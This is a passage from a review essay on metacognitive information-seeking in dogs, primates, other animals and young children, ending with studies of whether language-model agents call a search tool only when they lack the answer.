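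The dogs could have preferred the helpful person only because she led to more food. The researchers therefore tested seven new dogs with both people leading to food equally often. These dogs still went to the helpful person on 63% of trials.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that the dogs were doing something like sign-tracking, in which animals approach whatever predicts food. A pigeon, for example, will peck a light that comes on just before food arrives, even though the food would arrive anyway. Dogs might be drawn in the same way to a person whose behaviour indicates where food is. The experiments can't rule this out because the dogs never knew beforehand where the food was. To show that dogs seek help selectively, researchers would also need trials in which the dogs had seen where the food was hidden and so didn't need help.

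### Checking at a fence

Belger and Bräuer wanted a test in which dogs could search more naturally. They used two V-shaped wooden fences, each with a gap about 2 cm wide at the corner. An experimenter put a reward just behind one of the gaps. To get it, the dog had to go round the outer side of that fence, but it could first stop at either gap to look or sniff. On unseen trials, a curtain blocked the dog's view while the experimenter hid the reward.

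They ran three experiments, each with different dogs. The third had no unseen trials.

| | Toy or food | Sausage or dry food | Delays of 5–120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 48 | 24 | 25 |
| Correct on seen trials | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| Correct on unseen trials | 57% | 52% | – |
| Correct on unseen trials after checking | 68% | 60% | – |
| More checking on unseen trials? | Yes | Yes | – |
| Effect of reward or delay on checking | Slightly more for a toy (p = 0.054) | None | None significant |

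The dogs checked more on unseen trials than on seen ones in both experiments that compared the two, but they checked less than apes do. Belger and Bräuer timed the dogs' choices only on trials without a check. In the sample that a second observer scored in the first experiment, these were 182 of 240 food trials and 153 of 239 toy trials. The dogs therefore seem to have checked on about a quarter of food trials and a third of toy trials.

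Checking also helped the dogs less than looking helped the apes. In the second experiment, dogs that checked on unseen trials did no better than chance. Belger and Bräuer suggest that dogs sometimes noticed that they needed more information but couldn't hold back long enough to get it.

The difference between seen and unseen trials is good evidence that dogs respond to what they have seen, but it may partly result from their practice before the test. To enter the test, a dog had to repeatedly watch the experimenter hide the reward and then go round the right fence without checking. This practice rewarded dogs for going straight to the reward when they had seen where it was, but didn't teach them what to do when they hadn't. Belger and Bräuer argue that the dogs did not learn their flexible checking during the experiment, since checking in the first experiment declined from one session to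 the next, but the dogs could still have learned it during practice.

Some checks may also not have been attempts to get information. Belger and Bräuer counted a check whenever a dog hesitated for at least half a second with its mouth within 10 cm of a gap, so a dog that stopped there because it couldn't decide which way to go would have counted as checking. On seen trials, a dog might have gone to the gap because that was the shortest way to the food. Dogs find it hard to go round a V-shaped fence to reach something at its inner corner, and these dogs had to practise until they stopped trying to get the reward through the gap. Some of their checks on seen trials may have been renewed attempts to do this rather than examples of the passport effect.

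Dogs searching for their favourite toy found it more often than other dogs found food, and they tended to check more. When they didn't check, they also ran more slowly than the dogs searching for food. Belger and Bräuer think food may excite dogs too much for them to stop and check, although they also mention that a toy is bigger and might be easier to see through the gap.

Call's apes checked more when the food was better, but dogs did not. The dogs clearly knew which food was there, because they ran faster to the sausage than to the dry food. The result fits neither the passport effect, which predicts more checking for sausage, nor response competition, which predicts less. If better food gives a dog more reason to check but also makes it more impatient, the two effects might have cancelled out.

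### Delay, accuracy and smell

In the third experiment, the dogs always saw where the food went and then waited before the experimenter let them go.

| Delay | Correct | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 94% | 28% |
| 20 seconds | 95% | 27% |
| 60 seconds | 91% | 31% |
| 120 seconds | 91% | 35% |

The dogs became slightly but significantly less accurate as the delay grew, but their checking did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Belger and Bräuer infer that dogs lack the flexibility of apes.

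One possible explanation is a ceiling effect. In *Dogs Know When They Don't Know*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, Belger suggests that the dogs had little need to check because they were right 93% of the time. But she and Bräuer point out that Call's apes were about as accurate and still looked more after a longer wait. The two researchers leave open whether dogs would check more if they forgot more.

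The comparison with apes is not quite fair, because the dogs had less to gain from checking. An ape that looks into an open tube can see whether the food is there, but dogs that checked on unseen trials chose the right fence only 60–68% of the time. If a check leads to the right fence two times in three, a dog whose memory is right nine times in ten should trust its memory over the check. Even a dog that knew it might have forgotten would then have had little reason to check. This argument is weaker if the dogs usually detected the food at the gap and then ran the wrong way out of excitement, since checking would have been more informative than their choices suggest.

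The negative result is also less secure than it looks. Belger and Bräuer predicted that dogs would check more as the delay got longer, but they tested only whether checking differed among the four delays. A test for a steady increase would be better at detecting one. Based on the published averages and test statistic, it would give a p-value of about 0.03, assuming that the results varied about equally at each delay. This is weak evidence that dogs check slightly more after longer delays, and an effect this small needs confirming in more dogs.

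Call had measured forgetting on separate trials in which his apes couldn't look. Belger and Bräuer tried to do the same by putting thick mats in front of the gaps on half the trials, but the dogs checked just as often and were just as successful, apparently because they could smell the food. The experiment therefore had no measure of memory alone, and the dogs may have forgotten more than their 91% accuracy suggests.

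The dogs can't have learned much by smell from a distance, or they would have done better than 52% on unseen trials with food. But smell makes their information-seeking harder to observe. An ape has to bend down to look into a tube, whereas a dog might pick up a scent as it runs past a gap, without pausing long enough for an observer to record a check.

### Capuchins that look when they have no need to

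Capuchins, by contrast, look readily, but often when they already have the information. Paukner, Anderson and Fujita (2006), in *Redundant food searches by capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, gave five capuchins a choice of three tubes, some transparent and some opaque. The monkeys never watched the experimenter hide the food, but they could see it if it was in a transparent tube. When two tubes were transparent and both were empty, they could work out that the food was in the opaque one.

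Roberts and colleagues report that three of the five monkeys found the food nearly every time. These three looked down the transparent tubes as often as the opaque ones, whether or not the tubes held food. Paukner and her colleagues suggested that the monkeys might not have realized that the food they saw from above was the same food they saw through the end of the tube. If so, the monkeys misunderstood transparent tubes, and their extra looks are not evidence of whether they were aware of what they knew.

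*An assessment of memory awareness in tufted capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Basile, Hampton and colleagues, 2008) avoided this difficulty by using four opaque tubes and comparing trials in which the monkeys saw the food go in with trials in which they did not. In the first experiment, only one of five capuchins looked significantly more on unseen trials. After the researchers took steps to make sure the monkeys were paying attention when the food went in, three of the five looked selectively. The monkeys still looked on most trials of both kinds.

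Capuchins may look when they don't need to because looking takes little effort. Basile and colleagues tested this by making looking harder, expecting the monkeys to give up mainly the unnecessary looks. None of the five looked significantly more on unseen trials, which counts against low effort being the only reason capuchins look too much. But with five monkeys and results that changed from one experiment to the next, it is hard to know whether selective looking disappeared or became too weak to detect.

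Other capuchins have looked more selectively. Belger and Bräuer describe an experiment by Marsh and a colleague in which capuchins searched more when they hadn't seen where the food was than when they had. They also tended to search when they could have worked out where it was. Marsh and her colleague concluded that capuchins control their searching in this way only when they have seen the relevant information. When capuchins can look into cups from above or below, they also look more if the cups are opaque, but they don't reliably choose the view that would give them the missing information.

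Tests that don't involve looking for information raise similar doubts about capuchins. In *Exploring potential mechanisms underlying the lack of uncertainty*, capuchins judged whether a pattern was sparse or dense, and could also give an "uncertain" response. In earlier tests, the uncertain response led to a different kind of outcome than the other two, which might have discouraged the monkeys from using it. This time, all three responses determined only how long the monkey waited for a second task, in which it could earn food. None of the capuchins used the uncertain response appropriately, although they judged the patterns well.

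Smith, Smith and Beran (2018), in *Not Knowing What One Knows*, describe the capuchins' failure as meaningful because capuchins have consistently lacked metacognitive responses in tests that some other primates pass. This argument is stronger than one based on a single task, since a badly designed tube might explain why capuchins look too much but not why they also fail to report uncertainty about patterns.

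Some capuchins can respond to poor information, however, at least when a mistake is likely. In the experiment that Carruthers and Williams cite, capuchins sensibly declined difficult tests once a guess was likely to fail. Roberts and colleagues also describe a memory test in which one of two capuchins declined more often after longer delays and did better on the tests it chose to take. A high tolerance for risk might explain why capuchins did not decline other tests, but not why they look when they already know where the food is.

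### Pigeons, rats and one arctic fox

Experiments with pigeons show that impatience can easily be mistaken for a lack of interest in information. Roberts and colleagues describe one in which a pigeon could either take a colour-matching test immediately and be right half the time, or first spend five seconds viewing the colour it had to match and be right about 90% of the time. The pigeons soon stopped choosing to see the colour.

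The experimenters then made a pigeon wait before the test if it skipped the colour. With a five-second delay, which made the two options equally slow, the pigeons chose to see the colour about half the time. With a 7.5-second delay, they strongly preferred to see it, and they kept this preference when the delay went back to five seconds. They gradually lost the preference once the experimenters removed the delay.

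In a later experiment, researchers made guessing slower and more laborious, and five pigeons came to look at a useful colour on 87.5% of trials. Five control pigeons, for which the colour was useless, looked on 31%. Pigeons will therefore seek useful information if they don't have to wait longer for food. But these experiments had no trials in which the pigeons already knew the answer, so they can't show whether pigeons look selectively.

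Rats also failed one test and passed another. Five rats learned to turn left or right in a maze depending on whether a panel was black or white. The experimenters then gradually hid the panel behind a barrier, but a rat could see over it by standing on its hind legs. No rat did this, and once the barrier covered the whole panel, the rats were right only half the time. Roberts and colleagues accept that the rats may not have understood that standing up would help.

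In a second maze, nine rats could go to a side where coloured panels showed the way to food or to a side where the panels meant nothing. They went to the informative side on 89% of trials, although both sides gave food equally often. Like the dogs that went to a helpful person, the rats chose a source of information that the experimenters offered, but did not find a new one themselves. Sign-tracking could explain the choice in both cases.

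The only fox tested was Burton, a 13-year-old arctic fox. Eaton and colleagues chose the species because arctic foxes bury food and have to find it again. They gave Burton a box with two compartments and a transparent lid, which he could look through by standing on his hind legs. He looked only twice in 48 trials, both times when he had already seen where the food was. But he chose correctly on 71% of trials whether or not he had seen where the food was, perhaps because he could smell it or glimpse it through cracks in the box, in which case he had little reason to look through the lid.

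Eaton and colleagues then used three bins with windows at the back. Burton never went round to look. He chose correctly on two of the six trials in which he had watched the food go in and on two of the six in which he had not, so the trials provide little evidence about whether he knew when he was ignorant. He also had a painful spinal disease that made it hard for him to move, and his keepers had to put him down after two sessions.

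### How far the species differ

Roberts and colleagues propose that explaining why monkeys and apes look may require something like metacognition, while a form of sign-tracking may be enough to explain looking in other animals. Some later and less familiar evidence doesn't fit this division very well. Belger and Bräuer's dogs checked without being forced to choose between two sources of information. Eaton and colleagues cite an experiment in which western scrub jays, birds that hide food for later, looked into tubes more often when they had reason to be uncertain where the food was.

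The passport effect also doesn't separate animals that monitor their knowledge from those that don't. Roberts and colleagues describe how honeybees leaving a food source turn back and look at it, apparently to learn where it is. They look for longer when the sugar solution is stronger or the surroundings are more complicated, and for less time as the place becomes familiar. This resembles the way apes look more when the food is better, but a simple rule to spend longer learning about richer or less familiar places could easily produce it in bees without metacognition. The dogs' failure to check more for sausage is therefore weak evidence that they lack metacognition.

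The evidence is good for some primate species and thin for others. Subias and colleagues report no significant differences among the great apes on these tasks, and strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can accurately monitor some of their memories. They also note that most laboratory studies of monkeys have used rhesus monkeys. Hampton thinks metacognition may not be universal among primates, or may come much more easily to some species than to others. The second possibility fits capuchins better, since some look selectively or decline tests sensibly under the right conditions.

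Roberts and colleagues suggest that failures could be more informative if experimenters varied the number of hiding places, as in the experiment with orangutans. An animal that takes no account of its chance of being wrong should look equally often whether there are two hiding places or four. If dogs looked no more often with four, even when looking clearly revealed the food and they would otherwise have to guess, then impatience, smell and poor visibility would be much less convincing explanations for their failure.

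## Children who look before they can say that they do not know

If knowing one's own ignorance requires being able to report it, looking can never show that apes or monkeys have this knowledge. Researchers can test this requirement with children because they can both watch what children do and ask them what they know. The two measures don't always agree. In the original tube task, two-year-olds looked before choosing when they had not seen where the sticker went, but many five-year-olds say they know which toy is in a box when they could only guess.

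### Infants who ask a parent

In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (2016), Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider tested 80 infants aged about 20 months. An experimenter hid a toy under one of two boxes, and the infant pointed to the box it wanted. On eight of the ten test trials, the infant watched the experimenter hide the toy, and then a curtain covered both boxes for 3 to 12 seconds. On the other two, the curtain blocked the infant's view while the experimenter hid it.

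Half the infants first learned that a parent could help. On two practice trials in which they had not seen where the toy was hidden, the experimenter ignored their pointing and asked the parent instead. The parent waited for the infant to make eye contact, then pushed the correct box forward, so asking for help in this experiment meant looking at a parent. The other 40 infants had the same number of practice trials, but their parents never helped.

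When infants in the help group pointed, they were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% in the comparison group. The difference remained on trials in which the infants had watched the hiding (69% and 57%). The help group made fewer mistakes but about the same number of correct choices. Goupil and colleagues conclude that infants asked for help selectively to avoid mistakes.

The help group's 66% accuracy is hard to explain by its requests for help alone. An infant who doesn't know where the toy is will still point to the right box half the time, so asking instead of guessing should remove as many right answers as wrong ones. Suppose the comparison group remembered the toy's location on 12 of every 100 trials and guessed on the other 88, which would make them right 56 times. Infants with equally good memories would have to ask for help on about 62 of 100 trials to reach 66% accuracy on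 the rest. The help group asked only 1.42 times each, on average, in up to ten trials.

Either the infants could often tell that they were about to choose the wrong box, or something besides asking improved their scores. Goupil and colleagues reject greater motivation as an explanation because it should have produced more correct answers. But motivation could have added some correct answers while requests for help replaced some lucky guesses, leaving the total about the same. Greater motivation should also have helped the 14 infants in the help group who never asked, though, and they were right only 56% of the time. The difference between the groups may also be partly due to chance (p = 0.03).

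The timing of the requests is better evidence. The 21 infants analyzed asked for help more often when they had not seen the hiding. When they had seen it, they asked more often after longer delays. Practice could have taught them the first pattern, because they had received help only when they had not seen the hiding. It is less likely to have taught them the second. Call's apes similarly looked more after longer waits.

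A simpler explanation is that infants turn to a parent whenever they have no box to point to. Goupil and colleagues reply that infants in the comparison group sometimes looked at their parents too, but no more often on harder trials. This is good evidence that infants don't just look to a parent automatically for comfort. But the comparison group had never learned that looking at a parent would produce the toy. Infants who had learned this might look at a parent whenever they only weakly expected the toy to be in either box, without thinking about their own uncertainty.

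Goupil and colleagues also suggest that the infants consciously experience their uncertainty, since they communicate it to someone else. But an infant who looks at a parent may only be asking for the toy. Helming, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2024) distinguish noticing that one does not yet know something from questioning a belief one already has, and suggest that the infants may have done only the first.

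Infants seem to seek information from people even earlier. Bazhydai reports in *I don’t know but I know who to ask* that 12-month-olds chose the better-informed adult to ask, and did so only when they needed information. Outside the laboratory, toddlers in the study *Growing Communicators* sought information or help about five times an hour, in just over 8% of their interactions.

Some gestures look more like reports of ignorance. *Gestural and Prosodic Development Act as Sister Systems* describes a study that followed 64 American children from 14 to 42 months of age. By 22 months, a fifth of them had turned up their palms to signal that they did not know something. They began saying things like "I don't know" between 22 and 26 months.

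### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Children can therefore talk about their ignorance long before they start school, but they often fail to recognize it. In *Metacognition of Ignorance*, Perner (2011) asked whether children who wrongly claim to know something are unaware of their ignorance or only have trouble with words such as "know".

In *Escape From Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner studied this problem with a partial-exposure task. An experimenter showed a child two toys, hid one of them in a box behind a screen, and asked whether the child knew which toy was inside. In a total-ignorance task the child saw no toys beforehand, and in a complete-knowledge task the child saw the toy in the box. If children claimed to know, the experimenter asked whether they really knew or were just guessing, and counted those who admitted to guessing as correct.

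The first experiment included 92 children. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each age.

| | Age 2–3 | Age 4 | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw no toys | 97 | 84 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| Saw two toys, but not which one went in | 22 | 31 | 35 | 93 | 95 |
| Saw the toy in the box | 88 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even the youngest children who had seen no toys could say that they didn't know. But when children under six had seen two possible answers, they claimed about 70% of the time that they knew which was correct.

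The improvement at six partly reflects the follow-up question. Of the 40 children aged six or seven, 23 also claimed at first, at least once, that they knew, but 21 of them later admitted that they had guessed. Only five of the 45 younger children who claimed to know admitted this. The older children were therefore much better at telling a guess from knowledge when asked.

Rohwer and colleagues propose that young children rely on a feeling of competence. If a plausible answer comes easily to mind, they think they know it. A child who has just seen a toy pig and a toy train can easily answer "the pig", whereas a child who has seen no toys has nothing to suggest. Rohwer and colleagues doubt that the younger children misunderstood the question, because children of this age already use the words "know" and "guess" and associate "know" with greater certainty.

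Children might instead claim to know because the risk of being wrong is low. To test this, Rohwer and colleagues showed 101 children 2, 3, 5 or 10 toys before hiding one, so the chance of guessing correctly ranged from one in two to one in ten. The number of toys made no significant difference to how often the children admitted they did not know.

Unlike the orangutans that looked more often when there were more containers, the children apparently did not adjust their answers to their chance of being wrong. Rohwer and colleagues concede that the children may have felt less certain with more toys without being able to say so.

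They argue against this possibility using pilot studies with 57 children aged three to eight. A dog or a cat was hidden in a toy house, and the child could offer it a bone, a fish or both. Children won a star for offering both and lost a star for offering only one. Until about school age, they still acted as if they knew which animal was inside. If this result is reliable, young children overestimate their knowledge in some actions as well as in speech. But they may also have misunderstood why they should offer food that the animal could not eat.

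### Telling another person

In *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016) looked for a difference between what the same children did and what they said about their own knowledge. They tested 36 children aged three and four with a similar hiding game. An adult called Max couldn't see the box and wanted to know what was inside. The experimenter asked each child to help him, but said it was fine not to. Later, the experimenter repeated the game without Max and asked the children directly whether they knew what was inside.

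The children agreed to tell Max which toy was in the box on 63% of trials when they knew, 47% when they had seen two possible toys and 33% when they had seen none. When the experimenter asked them directly, they often claimed to know after seeing two toys. Kim and colleagues conclude that young children are implicitly aware of their ignorance but cannot yet report it reliably.

The figures for informing Max are weaker evidence than they appear. The children declined to tell him on 37% of trials even when they knew the answer, so some refusals probably came from shyness or lack of interest. The researchers report a significant linear decline across the three conditions, but because the conditions are evenly spaced, this test depends only on the difference between the first and the last. It doesn't show that children held back more after seeing two toys than when they knew the answer.

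The children's gestures provide more direct evidence. Kim and colleagues counted head tilts, head shakes, shrugs and looks away. Four-year-olds made these gestures significantly more often after seeing two toys than when they knew which toy was in the box. Three-year-olds' gestures did not differ between conditions.

Children also had to name a particular toy to help Max, but they could answer the direct question with a simple "yes". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why children performed differently on the two tasks, without any monitoring of knowledge. They reply that, to meet the greater demand, children may still have to monitor how informative their answer would be.

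### Asking the question differently

A newer study suggests that three-year-olds can also report partial ignorance under the right conditions. In *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments*, Meyer, Proft and colleagues (2026) hid one of three toy animals in a three-sided box. The child sat either at a clear window or at a side that did not show which animal it was. An adult partner, who could win a sticker by naming the animal, asked the child, "Do you know which animal it is?"

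The researchers varied the side of the box. In the last version, they removed the partner, and the experimenter who hid the animal asked the question. The table gives the percentage of trials on which three-year-olds said they did not know.

| | Animal not identifiable | Animal in clear view |
|---|---|---|
| Partner asked, blurry window | 81 | 2 |
| Partner asked, no window | 63 | 3 |
| Experimenter asked, no window | 45 | 5 |

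Children usually admitted their ignorance when first asked, so most were not just changing their minds because an adult had questioned them again. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people first develop explicit metacognition for cooperating with others. On this view, a partner who needs information gives a child a better reason to say "I don't know" than an experimenter who already knows the answer.

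However, the difference between the two versions without a window was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Even without a partner, children admitted ignorance about twice as often as the youngest children in Rohwer's experiment. The contrast between the sides of the box may have helped, as Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. A child at the clear window could see the animal while answering, so the contrast could also have encouraged children to answer correctly by reporting only whether they could see it. In Rohwer's complete-knowledge task, the box was closed when the experimenter asked.

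### Two readings of the difference

Children's actions and spoken reports could differ because children monitor their own uncertainty before they can describe it. On this reading, a toddler who looks into a tube or asks a parent for help already has a feeling of not knowing, and later learns to put it into words. Kim and colleagues suggest that action may draw on such feelings, while a spoken answer draws on a concept of knowledge that the child only partly understands.

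Alternatively, first-order uncertainty may explain why children look, and only saying that they don't know may require them to think about their own minds. A toddler could look into a tube without having the concept of knowledge, but would have to apply that concept to themselves to say "I don't know where the sticker is". Carruthers argues that people understand their own minds with the same ability they use to understand other people's.

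In *Knowing minds*, Kloo, Sodian and colleagues (2020) found some support for a link between understanding oneself and understanding others. They followed 67 children and gave them the partial-exposure task when they were five years and nine months old. Children who admitted their ignorance more often had been better, at age two and a half, at judging what another person could see (r = 0.35). At age five, they had also done better on a test about what one person believes about another's beliefs (r = 0.35). Both relationships remained after the researchers accounted for verbal intelligence and self-control.

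But Kloo and colleagues had expected the partial-exposure task to be especially closely related to this test of beliefs about beliefs, and when they repeated the test at the same age as the task, the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.09). Young children's overclaiming also can't come from a complete lack of the concept of knowledge, because in an earlier experiment that Rohwer and colleagues describe, no five- or six-year-old said that a puppet knew which of two balls was in a bag when the puppet had not seen the transfer. Children seem to judge whether other people know something by what those people have seen, but whether they know it themselves by how easily an answer comes to mind.

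These results suggest that being able to report one's ignorance is a poor requirement for knowing it. The same three-year-old might claim or deny knowing something depending on who asks and how, and it would be odd to conclude from this that the child's self-knowledge had changed. But a correct report doesn't prove self-monitoring either. A child who has seen no toys may say "I don't know" because no answer comes to mind, just as an ape may look into a tube because it has no location to act on.

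## When language models with a search tool choose to search

Researchers can watch what a language model does and ask it what it knows, as they can with children. They can also examine the numbers it computes before it acts. A language model agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools such as web search and reading the results. An agent that searches only when it could not have answered unaided is behaving like an ape that looks into the tubes only when it has not seen which one holds the food.

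### From tubes to search calls

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to search the web. This software, called a harness, supplies the model's instructions and tools and runs its actions. In *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the harness gives the model a question and a short description of the search tool. The model then writes either an answer or a request in a fixed format that contains the words to search for. If the model writes a request, the harness sends it to a search engine and adds up to five results to the text the model reads before answering. In one example, the model is asked what it knows about "CDA01", and the results describe a device for metering electric current.

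The tube task maps onto this fairly directly.

| Tube task | Search task |
|---|---|
| Looking into a tube | Calling the search tool |
| Choosing a tube | Giving the final answer |
| Seen trial | A question the model can answer unaided |
| Unseen trial | A question the model cannot answer unaided |
| Looking on a seen trial | Over-search |
| Choosing without looking on an unseen trial | Under-search |

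A model's decision to search differs from an ape's decision to look in two ways. Nobody tells an ape when to look, but the tool description in Wu and colleagues' harness includes an instruction to search when the model needs up-to-date or factual information it doesn't have. Searching can also make an answer worse, whereas looking into an open tube reliably shows whether the food is there. When Wu and colleagues made the open model GPT-OSS-120B search on every question, about a third of its most accurate answers got worse. A model might therefore have a good reason not to search even when it doesn't know the answer.

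The biggest difference between testing apes and testing language models is in how researchers find out what the subject knows. They can use a screen to control what an ape sees, but they have to estimate what a language model knows because nobody has a complete record of what it learned from its training text.

One method is to ask about events after the model's training cut-off, the date its training text ends. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test built on facts from a 90-day window, acknowledges that this boundary is blurred, because some facts leak out early and models have different cut-offs. Another method is to ask about things invented for the test. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up people and events that a model could look up only with the tool provided. These questions are the closest equivalent of a screen, but an unfamiliar name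 may also be a clue that a search is needed.

The best method is to ask a model each question without any tools, measure how often it answers correctly (its closed-book accuracy), and then ask the same question with a search tool available. This accounts for differences between models, since a question that is easy for one model may require another to search. It also lets researchers compare questions that look alike but differ in whether the model can answer them.

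### News and familiar facts

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, used news to separate what models knew from what they didn't. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model. Half were about facts in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. As far as the researchers knew, these articles appeared after the models' training cut-offs. The other half were about familiar facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Every question had four answers and a fifth option for "not enough information".

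Five commercial products answered each question once with their own company's search tool available and once without it. Without the tool, they got 98.5–99.5% of the familiar questions right, so these were good equivalents of seen trials. The news questions were less clearly equivalent to unseen trials, because the products were right 69–79% of the time when they chose to answer them without searching, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. Some questions evidently contained enough clues for a good guess.

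The table shows results, in percentages, with search available. It covers the three products whose searches Pathirage and Srijomkwan could most plausibly detect.

| | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar questions** | | | |
| Searched | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **News questions** | | | |
| Searched, correct | 77.0 | 77.5 | 19.9 |
| Searched, abstained | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
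| Searched, wrong | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Did not search, correct | 5.5 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| Did not search, abstained | 2.0 | 3.5 | 47.1 |
| Did not search, wrong | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.5 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90–92% of the news questions and on only two of the 200 familiar ones. This contrast is sharper than most apes or monkeys show in the tube task. Mistral Small rarely searched. Flawed questions probably caused some of the abstentions after a search, since a few questions referred to an unnamed "article" and others had wrong answers in the key.

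### Scoring the decision to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan summarize these results in two scores, each from −1 to 1. The Net Awareness Score covers the news questions. A product gains a point when it searches and then answers correctly. It loses a point when it doesn't search and either abstains or answers wrongly. It also loses a point when it answers correctly without searching but gives a reason that another language model, used as a judge, rates as a poor match for the correct explanation. All other outcomes count as zero. The score is the total divided by the number of questions.

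Without the judge, every correct answer given without a search counts as zero. GPT-5 mini gains 0.77 for correct answers after a search and loses 0.02 for abstaining and 0.01 for answering wrongly without one:

0.77 − 0.03 = 0.74.

For Mistral Small, the same calculation gives

0.199 − (0.471 + 0.105) ≈ −0.38.

With the judge, the scores are 0.72 and −0.51.

The Knowledge Integrity Score covers the familiar questions. A model gains a point for answering correctly without a search, if the judge accepts its reason, and loses a point for searching or abstaining. GPT-5 mini scores 0.98, Grok 4 Fast 0.97 and Mistral Small 0.99 when the judge is left out, and all three fall to between 0.76 and 0.80 when it is included. Nobody checked the judge against human opinion, so the scores without it are easier to interpret.

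Neither score is enough by itself. GPT-5 mini was right on 84% of the news questions it searched on. If it had searched on every question with equal success, its Net Awareness Score would have risen to about 0.84, but its Knowledge Integrity Score would have dropped to −1.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to behave this way, but only because of a programming error. The harness recorded a search whenever Gemini returned any response, which it did on all 400 questions. The measure for Claude 3.5 Haiku was also doubtful. According to the harness, it searched on 64% of the news questions, but it abstained on most of these, and many of its explanations described the dates as fictional or in the future. The search results may never have reached the step that produced the final answer. Pathirage and Srijomkwan had not kept the raw responses, so they couldn't check any of the search measures directly.

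The products also received different instructions. The researchers meant to tell all of them to search only for current information or obscure facts they didn't know, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction, and Grok 4 Fast received it with an irrelevant sentence about invoices. These two still behaved almost identically, which suggests that the instruction didn't cause their selectivity, though it could have made Mistral Small more reluctant to search.

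All five products are small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents search. But they show how hard it is to tell why a model searched.

### Searching because of the wording

A model could search selectively without any information about its own knowledge if the two kinds of question are worded differently. A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as a recent year, that can trigger a search regardless of what the model knows. Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained an obvious cue such as a year, "November", "latest" or "today", but only one of the familiar questions did.

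| News questions searched | With a time cue | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small seems to have searched almost entirely in response to the cue, since about 37 of its 39 searches were on questions that contained one. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast also searched more when a question contained a cue, and their Net Awareness Scores were 0.83–0.85 on those questions and 0.57–0.58 on the others.

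But these cues cannot explain most of GPT-5 mini's selectivity. It searched on 82% of the news questions that lacked a time cue and on only about 1% of the familiar questions, nearly all of which also lacked one.

This remaining difference could come from knowledge or from cues that the researchers didn't count. A question about a price change in rupees in one city resembles a news item even without a date, while a question about which treaty regulates the arms trade resembles a school test. A person could probably sort most of the 400 questions into the two groups without knowing any of the answers. In Hampton's terms, the wording is a public cue, like the screen in the tube task.

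Pathirage and Srijomkwan accept this limitation. They describe their scores as measures of what triggers searches in particular products, "not metacognition in a strict sense".

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also search more when the results are poor and when the question is part of a longer conversation. It suggests that models may treat an unanswerable question as one they haven't searched hard enough to answer.

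### Abstaining without searching

Mistral Small's most puzzling behaviour was choosing "not enough information" on 90 news questions without using the search tool, which could have supplied the information. Having the tool made little difference to how often it abstained on news questions (43% without search, 47% with it) or to its accuracy (39% without, 42% with). But when it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39.

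Without search, the model abstained on at most 0.5% of the familiar questions, so it wasn't inclined to abstain on everything. It must have been responding to some difference between the two sets, whether in its own knowledge or in the wording, but that difference didn't lead it to search. Some of the chimpanzees that never looked into a tube may likewise have been sensitive to a difference that didn't lead them to look.

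The Net Awareness Score cannot represent this possibility because it counts an abstention without a search as a failure of awareness. Pathirage and Srijomkwan acknowledge that a better score would separate noticing a gap in knowledge from acting on it.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on factual multiple-choice questions that they had to answer without written reasoning, and concludes that models use signals related to confidence when deciding whether to abstain. If Mistral Small does this too, such a signal could influence its choice among the five options, while time cues mostly determine whether it searches. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits both the model's frequent abstentions and the wording of the questions on which it searched.

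### Testing each question separately

Researchers can reduce the problem of wording by measuring closed-book accuracy on every question. Wu and colleagues did this with six open models and GPT-5.5, in a version dated April 2026. In their main search task, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other things from real conversations with ChatGPT. About half had no Wikipedia page. Another language model checked the claims in each paragraph against the web, and the score was the proportion it judged correct.

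Each model did the task without search, with a compulsory search, and with a free choice of whether to search. Wu and colleagues also calculated the best possible score by taking the better of the first two answers to each question. The fifth column below gives the score each model could expect if it searched as often as it chose to, but on random questions.

| | No search | Always search | Own choice (searched) | Random choice | Best in hindsight |
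|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 |

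Llama always searched and Mistral never did, so neither was selective. GPT-OSS-120B was selective, searching on only 30% of the questions but gaining 0.11 of the 0.15 points it would have gained by searching on all of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B also did better than chance at choosing which questions to search on.

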